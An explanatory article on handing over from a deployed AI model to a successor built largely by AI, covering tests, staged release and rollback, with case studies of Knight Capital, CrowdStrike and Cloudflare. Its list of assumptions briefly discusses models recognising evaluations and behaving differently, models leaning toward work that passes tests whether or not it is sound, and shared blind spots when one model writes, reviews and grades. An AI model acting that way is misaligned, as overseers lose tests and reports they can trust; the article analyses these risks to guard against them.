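# Replacing a deployed AI model with a successor built largely by AI: tests, staged release and rollback

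## What a handover is and what changes when AI builds the successor

A handover is the process by which a new AI model, the successor, takes over the work of an older one, the incumbent. It runs from the first tests of the successor to the retirement of the incumbent. Companies that make large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, go through this several times a year. Much of their method comes from ordinary software engineering, where teams have been replacing one version of a program with the next for decades. Since about 2025, however, the incumbent has done much of the work of building its successor. The company has to decide what to check before switching, how gradually to switch, and what to keep so that it can reverse the switch.

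### From training to retirement

To train a model, a program feeds a very large body of text through a neural network and adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the network predicts the text well. The model then learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it also attempts tasks in a practice environment that scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The result is a file of weights that nobody wrote and that nobody can read the way an engineer reads a program.

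The company then tests the model and, if satisfied with the results, starts internal deployment, in which its own staff and systems use the model before or without public release. Outsiders hear little about this stage. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025. According to its January 2026 report on the workshop, *When AI Builds AI*, companies often use new models for their own AI research before releasing them to the public. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) has two entries for the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, the first for internal access and the second for release.

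At public release, the company makes the successor available in apps and through the programming interface that other companies build on. The incumbent normally stays available alongside it for a while, and is retired when the company stops serving it. The incumbent's weights may still be stored after that, but running it as a service again would also require servers, the surrounding software and the settings used with that model.

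The successor takes over at different times for different users. Staff move their coding agents to it early, and the chat app changes its default model later. Businesses that tuned their products to the incumbent may keep using it until its retirement date forces them to switch.

### Serving customers and building the next model

The same model weights may serve customers and do the company's own AI research, but replacing the model carries different risks in each job. When a successor answers customers badly, people notice and complain, and the company can stop most of the damage by putting the incumbent back. A successor that works on AI research writes training code, prepares data, runs experiments and helps test later models, and that work remains in use after the successor is withdrawn. If the successor was subtly faulty, putting the incumbent back prevents new faults but leaves the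 old ones in the codebase, the datasets and possibly a half-trained model. Finding them requires a lineage record, which is a log of the models, data and code that went into each later model.

Timing makes this harder because internal use tends to come first, so a model may have spent weeks working on its own replacement before customers can use it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) makes the general point that the more of the work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. Anthropic considers it possible that the rare misalignment in today's models, meaning behaviour at odds with what their makers intended, will compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood.

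### How much of the building AI does

An AI-built successor is a model for which AI systems did most of the coding, data generation, experiments or testing. Any one of these is enough. AI's share of the work varies among them, and only some have figures. Most of the figures are for Anthropic, and other laboratories may be ahead or behind.

Code is the clearest case. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tried to estimate the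 effect on research output. If a line of code is as good as it was before 2025, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than double what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with the modelling, and the assumption about quality is a strong one, since many at Anthropic thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026.

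Claude also runs experiments well once someone has set the goal. With each release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it does not predict the gain on real training runs, but the comparison with a person on the same task is fair. OpenAI seems to be at a similar stage. Scribner (2026) reported in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that an employee there described the training of new experimental models as largely automated, with AI systems running the experiments that people direct.

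How well a model chooses what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic's researchers selected 129 moments from real sessions because the person had made a poor choice, and showed various models only the work up to that point. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the person's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, the models' choices were judged better only about 20% of the time.

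A more ambitious trial gave a group of Claude agents an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had still chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

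There is little public information about AI's role in producing training data, and in June Anthropic gave no figure for its share. A model can write the example answers a successor learns from, score the successor's attempts, or build the practice environments for reinforcement learning. A forum post, *the low hanging fruit of ai self improvement*, treats building these environments as the same kind of task as turning any other specification into software. If that is right, the 80% figure for code already includes some of the work of making training material, though Anthropic did not break the figure down that way.

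AI's work is easiest to overlook in testing. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they can merge. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. A Claude judge also decided which coding sessions counted as successes in the company's statistics.

The broadest measure of how much AI builds AI, which is also the best available estimate, was itself produced largely by AI. It is an index of Anthropic's own automation, which the company published in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index grades research tasks from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no person involved. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people supervise. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic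 says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the headline figure. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives more detail. The 26% is for August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, and none was at full autonomy. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records. Claude then investigated how much AI took part in each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades.

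An outside assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out in November. A small team spent 11 weeks with internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot rework the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that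 METR found most informative.

Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided AI is the plausible cause. The company wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public figures that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in METR's assessment. For a handover, the pace matters about as much as the share, because if the same gain in capability arrives in half the time, the company has half the time to test it.

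People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to AISI. Anthropic says people are still better than AI at picking problems worth the effort, telling sound results from doubtful ones, and seeing when to abandon an approach. Approving a successor means deciding whether to trust a set of test results, so on this account people should do it for now. But they may see little of the AI's work before they decide. Monitoring software at Anthropic flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer, according to IT之家.

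### Verification, staged exposure and rollback

A handover needs a way to judge whether the successor is good enough, a way to limit the damage if that judgment is wrong, and a way to return to the previous model.

Verification covers the tests and reviews. A company can organise them as gates, decision points that a successor may pass only if someone has produced specified evidence. For a high-stakes use, that evidence may be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Staged exposure means giving a new version more users, permissions or autonomy step by step, with a check at each step. Rollback means returning to an earlier version after a release has gone wrong. The natural choice is the last known good version, which is the most recent one that worked acceptably in real use and that the company can still run.

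Software teams combine tests, staged release and rollback in a standard sequence. Suppose an online shop with 50,000 orders a day wants to replace the program that computes its delivery charges, and the only intended change is that heavy parcels should cost more. The engineers first test the new version on 800 stored orders with known correct charges. It gets three wrong, and they fix it until all 800 pass.

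The next step is shadow running, in which the new version receives real inputs and the team records its outputs without using them. For a day, both versions compute the charge for every order, and customers pay the old version's charge. Their charges differ on 620 orders. 600 are for heavy parcels, whose charges were meant to change, and the other 20 are for deliveries to islands, which the new version charges twice. Each of the 20 is a negative flip, a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. The stored tests missed the fault because nobody had thought to include an island delivery.

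After that repair, the team tries a canary release, in which it sends a small share of real traffic to the new version and compares the results with the old one. One per cent of traffic is 500 orders a day. Under the old version about 2 customers in 500 hit an error at payment, and under the new one 15 do, because the new charge does not display on one make of phone. Shadow running could not have revealed this, since no customer saw the output. The old version never stopped running, so the engineers can roll back in a minute by sending the 1% to it again. At full release the same fault would have affected 1,500 customers a day. After another repair and a canary release that shows no problems, the team extends the release to 5%, 25% and finally all orders, and keeps the old version ready for some weeks.

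AI companies can do most of this with a model. They run benchmarks, compare the successor's answers with the incumbent's, then move some users to the successor and monitor the results. This works less well for agents, because an agent's second action depends on what its first one did. A team that records the actions without carrying them out therefore learns little beyond the first step. For agents, it is more often useful to expand permissions in stages, such as letting the successor read files before it may change them.

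### What the sequence takes for granted

The delivery program was easy to replace because it met five conditions that the engineers never had to think about. All five are less certain to hold for a trained model, and even less certain when AI built that model.

1. People can read the change. The engineers could compare two versions line by line. Two models differ in billions of weights, and a list of the differences explains nothing. What people can still read is the training code and the data, but there is now far more of it, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. One employee, speaking of days when everything breaks, admitted to having "no idea what I've been up to anymore".

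2. Tests are repeatable. The same order always produced the same charge. A language model usually picks its words with an element of chance, so one pass is only a sample from a rate. Tests also wear out. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. And if each incumbent writes new tests for its successor, the scores of two generations may no longer be comparable.

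3. The software behaves the same in a test as in use. Language models can show evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably undergoing a test, which may change its behaviour. When AI systems write both the tests and the training data, traces of the tests can end up in the data and make them easier to recognise.

4. The company can restore the old version. Keeping the incumbent's weights is cheap. By the time anyone wants them back, though, the successor may have rewritten the software around them, and its code and data may already be part of the model after it. Reloading a file reverses none of that.

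5. The builder has no stake in the result. The shop's engineers gained nothing from a hidden fault, and the old program had no hand in writing the new one. An AI builder has tendencies that came from its own training, and it may pass some of them on through the data it makes. No intention is necessary for this to go wrong. A model whose training rewarded it for passing tests will lean towards work that passes tests, whether or not the work is sound. And if copies of one model write the code, review it and grade the outcome, a blind spot in that model goes unnoticed at every step.

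## Knight Capital in 2012, where undoing the update made the loss worse

Returning to an earlier version can be dangerous even with ordinary software. On 1 August 2012, a faulty update at Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, cost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Staff tried to undo the update during that time, which made the losses worse. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which contains the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator of US stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying those findings.

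### A reused flag and a missed server

The fault was in SMARS, the program that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. SMARS took in a "parent" order from a customer and sent out one or more "child" orders to fill it. One feature of SMARS, called Power Peg, ran when a particular flag was set to "yes". A counter added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS and did not retest Power Peg, which from then on would have kept sending child orders after the parent order was full. This did no harm for seven years because nothing triggered Power Peg.

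In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part. The new code reused the old flag. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that the flag could only start the new code. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few of the eight servers each day, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

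Installing the code over several days probably tested very little, even though it resembled staged exposure. The exchange's programme did not begin until 1 August, so the servers are unlikely to have handled any flagged orders before then.

### The morning of 1 August

At about 8:01 an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight's staff by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to find the fault.

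From 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's systems detected that the parent orders had been filled, but it did not pass this on to SMARS. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to an open order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block orders. The monitoring screen neither showed the limit nor raised an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Since the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the growing position came from.

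The order gives no clock times after the opening, but press reports give some. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, includes a New York Times analysis of volume on the exchange. Volume was 12% above the average of the previous seven days in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. Exchange officials phoned Knight at about 9:35, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), and had to call several times before they decided to shut the firm off. Volume peaked at 9:58, at six times the average, and was close to normal by 10:15. Neither the order nor these reports give the time of the attempted rollback, so they do not show whether it was linked to the peak.

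The 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, put the final trading loss at $461.1 million. Few of the trades could be reversed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging*, the exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks and undid some trades in six. A $400 million rescue then gave most of the company to outside investors.

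### Why the old version was no longer safe

While SMARS was still sending orders, Knight's technology staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. That brought back the version from before 27 July, which contained Power Peg. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so they now started Power Peg on all eight servers instead of one.

| Version on the server | Order without the flag | Order with the flag |
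|---|---|---|
| Old | Normal routing | Power Peg runs and does not stop |
| New | Normal routing | The new code runs correctly |

Until the launch, every order belonged in the middle column. The old version had worked there for years, so it looked like the last known good version. On 1 August some orders moved to the right-hand column, where the old version had never worked. The staff changed the row on seven servers. They needed either to change the column, by stopping the flag, or to change the row on the eighth server. Disconnecting SMARS was the only remedy that needed no diagnosis. To find the cause, they had to look through eight sets of software, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*.

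It would be unfair to call the rollback careless. The web engineer John Allspaw points out in his blog post *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013) that going back to the last working version is a natural response when new code misbehaves. He also objects to reading the SEC's order as an explanation of the accident. The SEC compared what the firm did with what the rules required, and left out what the staff could see and why a rollback looked promising to them. Those omissions are a good reason not to judge the staff, but they do not cast doubt on how the rollback made the loss worse.

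### Rehearsing the rollback

A rollback is also a release, because it puts a version into service under conditions that may be new to it, usually in a hurry. Knight could have rehearsed its rollback on a test server before the launch by installing the new code, removing it and then sending a single order with the flag set, which would have been enough to start Power Peg.

The same rehearsal makes sense for an AI model. For a chat model such as GPT-4o, it has to cover the system prompt and settings as well as the weights, and for an agent it also has to cover the tools and memory. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes treating rollback as a tested recovery procedure. The package to keep includes the earlier configuration, the tool versions, the routing state, the steps for converting stored memory and the feature flags, which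 might have helped Knight. Nobody has yet tried this design on a real agent, but measurements from a related system suggest that rehearsals would reveal problems. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to embodied agents, such as robots, by disturbing the agents after the upgrade with problems such as sensor noise and delayed movements. Although the system's designers had planned for rollback, only about 80% of the rollbacks succeeded, and the agents' success at their tasks recovered only in part.

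Even if the weights load without trouble, the incumbent has to work with prompts written for the successor. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model on another, in 49 pairings. The borrowed prompt helped in 31, hurt in 16 and made no difference in two. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which used a language reasoning test, borrowed prompts were mostly neutral or harmful and lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. Borrowed prompts therefore don't always do harm, but a company cannot tell from the average whether they will in its own pairing.

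A rollback may also put the incumbent in a harness built for its successor. A harness is the program that supplies a model's prompts and tools and carries out its actions. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark, so the incumbent's old test scores are a poor guide to how it will perform in the successor's harness. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes how a model that has memorised one harness goes stale as the harness improves. Its remedy is to train the model on many variations of the harness. To prepare for a rollback, developers would have to do this while the incumbent is still in training, long before anyone knows what the successor's harness will look like.

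A model rollback can also lose things that users have gained. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of several models grade how well a text answers a search query, keeping the instructions the same across versions, and compared the grades with human ones. With one set of instructions, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of the grades from right to wrong, a change known as a negative flip. Moving back would turn about 22% from right to wrong, because the newer version gets many more right. Anyone who relied on those grades would experience the rollback as a faulty update. The company should count negative flips in both directions before the handover, while it can still run the two versions side by side.

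Rehearsing a rollback to an old model takes more work than rehearsing Knight's would have. One order with the flag set would have exposed Power Peg, but a drop of a few points in accuracy shows up only over hundreds of cases. The result also stops being valid once the prompts or tools change again, so the company must either repeat the rehearsal or keep a complete, working copy of the old harness.

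Rolling back an agent also requires a separate saved copy of its memory. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves versions of an agent's memory so that an operator can restore an earlier one. It also considers alternatives that take less work, one of which is to leave the later memories in place and tell the model to answer as if they were gone. That relies on the model to ignore what it can still read, which is a weak basis for a rollback ordered because the model misbehaved.

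### Versions mixed without anyone knowing

Knight's staff believed that eight servers ran the same code. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the incident, and almost the same advice applies to AI models. A company can compare a fingerprint of the weights file, along with the prompt and settings, across all its servers. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends specifying an exact model version and logging it with every decision, because cloud providers may change their models without notice.

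A mismatch between a model and its tools is harder to spot. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found a close modern counterpart to Knight's flag in the software that lets AI agents use GitHub, a site where programmers store code. A request for a new repository that does not mention privacy creates a private one under version 1.4 but a public one under version 1.3. In one experiment, a model wrote the request after reading the description of version 1.4, and the experimenters rolled the tool back to 1.3 before releasing the request. Every request held back this way became a request for a public repository, though neither the model nor what it had written had changed. When two old and two new servers ran together, the outcome depended on which server received the request.

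Requests that stated the privacy setting explicitly kept their meaning under both versions. Knight could have protected itself similarly by giving the new programme a new flag, which would have left Power Peg inactive on the eighth server. Engineers can apply this to tools by never giving an old field a new meaning and by stating every important setting explicitly. Comparing the tools' descriptions is not enough, because Kim and Kang also found versions that behaved differently despite having the same relevant description.

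No such rule covers ordinary language in a prompt. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, agreement with the human grades on one set of queries fell from 56% to 36% under one set of instructions and rose from 39% to 45% under another. Nobody can list in advance the phrases that two models will respond to differently, so the only way to check is to run both on the same cases.

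A company may still want to mix versions on purpose, for instance by sending the requests that the successor is most likely to get wrong to the old model. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tried this with a tenth of the traffic. It compares ways of choosing those requests for three updates, and only one update showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. In the other two, the old model did not clearly fix more errors than it introduced.

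### Authority to stop everything

Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it misbehaved, although one of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown for some strategies. The SEC held that technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Written guidance would not have been enough if nobody felt free to use it. In July 2015 the New York Stock Exchange found a fault in its own systems and chose to stop trading for about three hours. Allspaw (2019) reprinted a letter he and three colleagues wrote at the time praising that decision. The New York Times rejected the letter and ran a piece that, in Allspaw's summary, called the halt unnecessary. People who stop a system early can rarely prove that they were right, so a company has to decide beforehand who may do it and support them afterwards. Lonkar likewise asks for a stated condition for stopping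 and a named authority to stop before any canary release of an agent.

All of this applies directly to models, and OpenAI built a fast halt for its own model workloads in 2026. Knowing when to use it is harder. Knight could have known to halt within a minute by comparing the millions of orders leaving SMARS with the 212 entering it. Limits on an agent's spending or number of actions catch the same kind of runaway activity, but they do not catch a successor that writes a normal amount of subtly faulty code.

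Stopping the model also creates a problem that Knight did not face. If an AI company's engineers use the successor to investigate faults, a full halt takes away their main tool when they need it. They need either another model that does not depend on the halted systems or enough practice at investigating faults without one.

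## CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025, where updates skipped staged release

Knight Capital spread its installation over several days but checked little along the way. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare were more careful with code, releasing it in stages, but both used a much faster route for changes they classed as configuration. The updates that led to their outages took that faster route.

### A field that no test had read

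CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is security software that runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the machine.

New versions of the sensor contain new code. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends small files of patterns, which the sensor compares with activity on the machine. This lets the company respond to a new kind of attack without changing the code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classifies these files as "configuration data".

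In February 2024, version 7.11 of CrowdStrike's sensor added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. A definitions file specified 21 fields for each detection pattern, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch caused no harm while the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, because the sensor then did not look up a 21st value. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases had a wildcard in that field, as did the first four patterns it released, in March and April.

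On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns in a new version of a file called Channel File 291. One of them required a specific value in the 21st field. Before release, a program called the Content Validator checked the patterns against the definition with 21 fields, so it found nothing wrong, and it did not run them on a sensor. On customers' machines, the sensor looked for a 21st value, read past the end of its list of 20 and crashed Windows.

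CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons why the company trusted the update: the feature had passed a stress test in March, the validator had approved the new patterns, and earlier patterns had worked. Only the validator had checked the new patterns. Microsoft's certification of the sensor did not cover them, because it applies to each sensor release and the pattern files that exist at the time.

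New sensor code went first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Pattern files skipped these stages so that CrowdStrike could respond to attacks quickly, and customers with older sensors received them just as soon. A canary release of a few minutes on CrowdStrike's own computers would probably have exposed the fault, because the sensor crashed the next time Windows notified it of a message between programs.

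### Withdrawn in 78 minutes, repaired in ten days

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it with a good one at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file had reached about 8.5 million Windows devices by then. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the 8.5 million belonged to organisations that run critical services.

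Machines that came online after 05:27 were unaffected. Those that had already crashed still had the bad file on disk. The sensor loads early when Windows starts, so many crashed again before they could download the good file. Stanford University IT's *CrowdStrike Outage* told users they might have to reboot more than once before the machine stayed connected long enough to download the file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) recommended a network cable because a wired connection starts faster than Wi-Fi.

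If rebooting failed, somebody had to repair the machine by hand. The steps in CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) were to start Windows in safe mode, find and delete the faulty file, and restart. A machine with an encrypted disk might also need a recovery key. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, which was close to a full recovery because the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

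CrowdStrike withdrew the update in 78 minutes, which prevented new damage, but repairing the damage already done took ten days. A company that measures only how fast it can roll back would have rated this incident a fairly quick success, because that measure leaves out the repair time.

CrowdStrike then changed the sensor to check the length of the list before reading from it. New tests put a value other than a wildcard in every field, and CrowdStrike now tests each new pattern separately before release. It also releases pattern files in stages, with a waiting period after each. CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* reported that an executive, Adam Meyers, told Congress that "we are now treating the content updates as code". CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reported that customers could also keep their machines on a particular version of the content, and that the sensor could detect repeated crashes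 and switch the machine to safe mode by itself. Of these changes, the automatic switch helps most with repair, because it doesn't depend on a person reaching each machine.

### Cloudflare's feature file

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors and filters out malicious traffic. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely a request is to come from a bot. The model uses about 60 traits of each request, called features, which are listed in a "feature file". In 2025 a database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new copy to its whole network so that the model could keep up with new bots.

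Cloudflare (2025) traced its outage of 18 November to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that generated the feature file asked for a table's columns without specifying a database. Before the change, it returned columns from only one database. Afterwards, it also returned duplicate columns from a second, which took the file past 200 features. Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles each request, had reserved memory for at most 200. Its code did not handle the resulting error, so the proxy crashed and visitors saw error pages.

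The query produced the new feature file without anyone deciding to release it or editing the model or the query. An approval process that starts with an engineer's request would therefore not have stopped the file. Cloudflare needed to check every file the query produced.

Cloudflare was making the permissions change gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time, and this made the fault harder to find. The query produced a bad file when it ran on a part with the new permissions and a good one otherwise. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal error, so the engineers suspected an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which ran outside the company's network, went down at the same time by coincidence. The failure became constant once the whole cluster had the new permissions. Staged exposure helps if someone is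 comparing the updated part with the rest. Here the change was in a database and the symptoms were in web traffic, so nobody made that comparison in time.

Some customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. As a result, websites with rules for blocking bots also blocked real visitors. For an AI company, this failure is more worrying than the crash, because a faulty model usually keeps answering.

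The first errors reached customers at 11:28. By 13:37 the engineers were working to restore the last known good version of the feature file. At 14:24 they stopped the automatic production of new files, because a bad copy could have replaced the good one within minutes. They tested the old file, sent it to the whole network by 14:30 and restarted the proxy. Most traffic recovered, but a backlog of login attempts then overwhelmed the customer dashboard for a while, and the last services came back at 17:06. Unlike Knight's old code, the old file was safe to restore, because the proxy could still read it and nothing depended on the new one.

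### Code Orange and its results

Seventeen days later Cloudflare had a second outage. Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day that engineers had been gradually rolling out a larger memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool did not support the larger buffer, so they turned the tool off with a kill switch, sent through a configuration system that reached every server within seconds. The kill switch had worked in earlier incidents but had never been used on a rule of this type, and it triggered a bug that had been in the older proxy for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Because using a kill switch changes a running system, an AI company with a fast way to halt its models needs to test it on every type of workload before an emergency.

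Cloudflare had already promised to stage its configuration changes but had not finished the work. On 19 December it announced a programme to do so, called "Code Orange: Fail Small" (Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, 2025). The company already released software to its own employees first and then to a growing share of customers, with automatic rollback if something looked wrong. The programme was meant to extend this process to configuration, make systems cope better with bad input, and give engineers emergency access. During the outages, some staff could not reach the tools they needed for the repair because Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products.

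The programme itself then contributed to an outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new task meant to replace the risky manual removal of blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted on the network. Because of a bug, the task's query returned every customer-owned block instead of only those awaiting removal, and the task began to delete them. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks had gone offline. Most customers were unaffected because the task worked through the blocks one after another.

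Stopping the task did not restore the 1,100 blocks. Some customers reconnected theirs through the dashboard, and Cloudflare restored many more within two hours. About 300 blocks had also lost the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's services. Engineers had to rebuild those settings by hand and finished more than four hours after the deletions stopped. Cloudflare was building a snapshot system that would have allowed a quick return to the earlier state, but it was not yet in use.

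In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that the programme was complete. A new system called Snapstone packages a configuration change, releases it gradually and reverses it if the network's health gets worse. If a server receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the previous one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If there is no previous file, each service follows its own default, which is either to let traffic through with reduced protection or to block it. Engineers have backup access to 18 important internal services, and more than 200 people practised using it in April. AI reviewers check all code against engineering rules and send possible violations for manual review.

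Cloudflare believes this work would have prevented both outages of 2025. That is convincing for the November crashes, which would have been obvious in the first small share of traffic. It is less certain for the older proxy, where every score fell to zero without causing an error. The health checks would have to measure the scores as well as the error rate to catch that. Cloudflare also says only that configuration changes are gradual "in most cases", so a fast route still exists for some.

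### What should count as a new version of a model

Both companies chose the release route by whether an update was code or data, although a data file could do as much damage as code. They also treated similar things differently. CrowdStrike shipped its machine-learning models with the sensor code, so the models went through every stage, while Cloudflare sent its model's feature file by the fast route. A better rule is to put every change that can affect behaviour through the same gates, whatever the company calls it.

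AI companies need this rule even more, because little of what determines a model's behaviour is code. The weights are data, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a company places before each conversation) is plain text that someone can edit in a minute. The table shows one way to apply the rule.

| Part of the system | Counts as a new version | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any change, however small | Loading the same file on another server |
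| System prompt | Any edit to text that many users share | One user's request |
| Tools | A new tool, a new version or description of one, or wider permissions | The results of one search |
| Memory | New rules for saving or retrieving, or a new entry that many agents share | A note about one user that only that user's agent reads |
| Safety filters | A new filter, threshold or list of forbidden content | A decision to block one message |

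Memory is the hardest of these, because it is supposed to change all the time. Suppose 10,000 coding agents share a store of notes, and one of them saves a note that a security check is unnecessary. Every agent that looks up the topic may then skip the check. That note is much like Cloudflare's feature file. The company can't run a week of tests on each new note, but it can check each one automatically and show it to a few agents before the rest.

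The best argument for a fast route is that when people discover a new way to get dangerous help from a model, the company wants a safety filter to block it within hours. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had the same good reason for their fast routes. But Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are "rarely necessary", and even an urgent filter can run on a small share of traffic for 20 minutes first. That is long enough to catch a filter that blocks everything, but not one that refuses slightly too many medical questions, so the company still has to run the full tests after the emergency release and keep the old filter ready.

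It also has to decide beforehand what happens if a filter stops working. Cloudflare generally prefers to let traffic through, which makes sense for a bot detector on a shopping site. If a filter that blocks help with biological weapons fails, the model should instead stop answering the requests that the filter was meant to check.

An update can pass the same gates without repeating every test. If a company changes one sentence of the system prompt, it can rerun the tests that sentence might plausibly affect, along with a short general set. It should run them on the whole combination of weights, prompt, tools, memory rules and filters, and give that combination a single version number. Otherwise its safety tests will leave part of the deployed system uncovered, just as Microsoft's certification did not cover the pattern files that CrowdStrike released afterwards.

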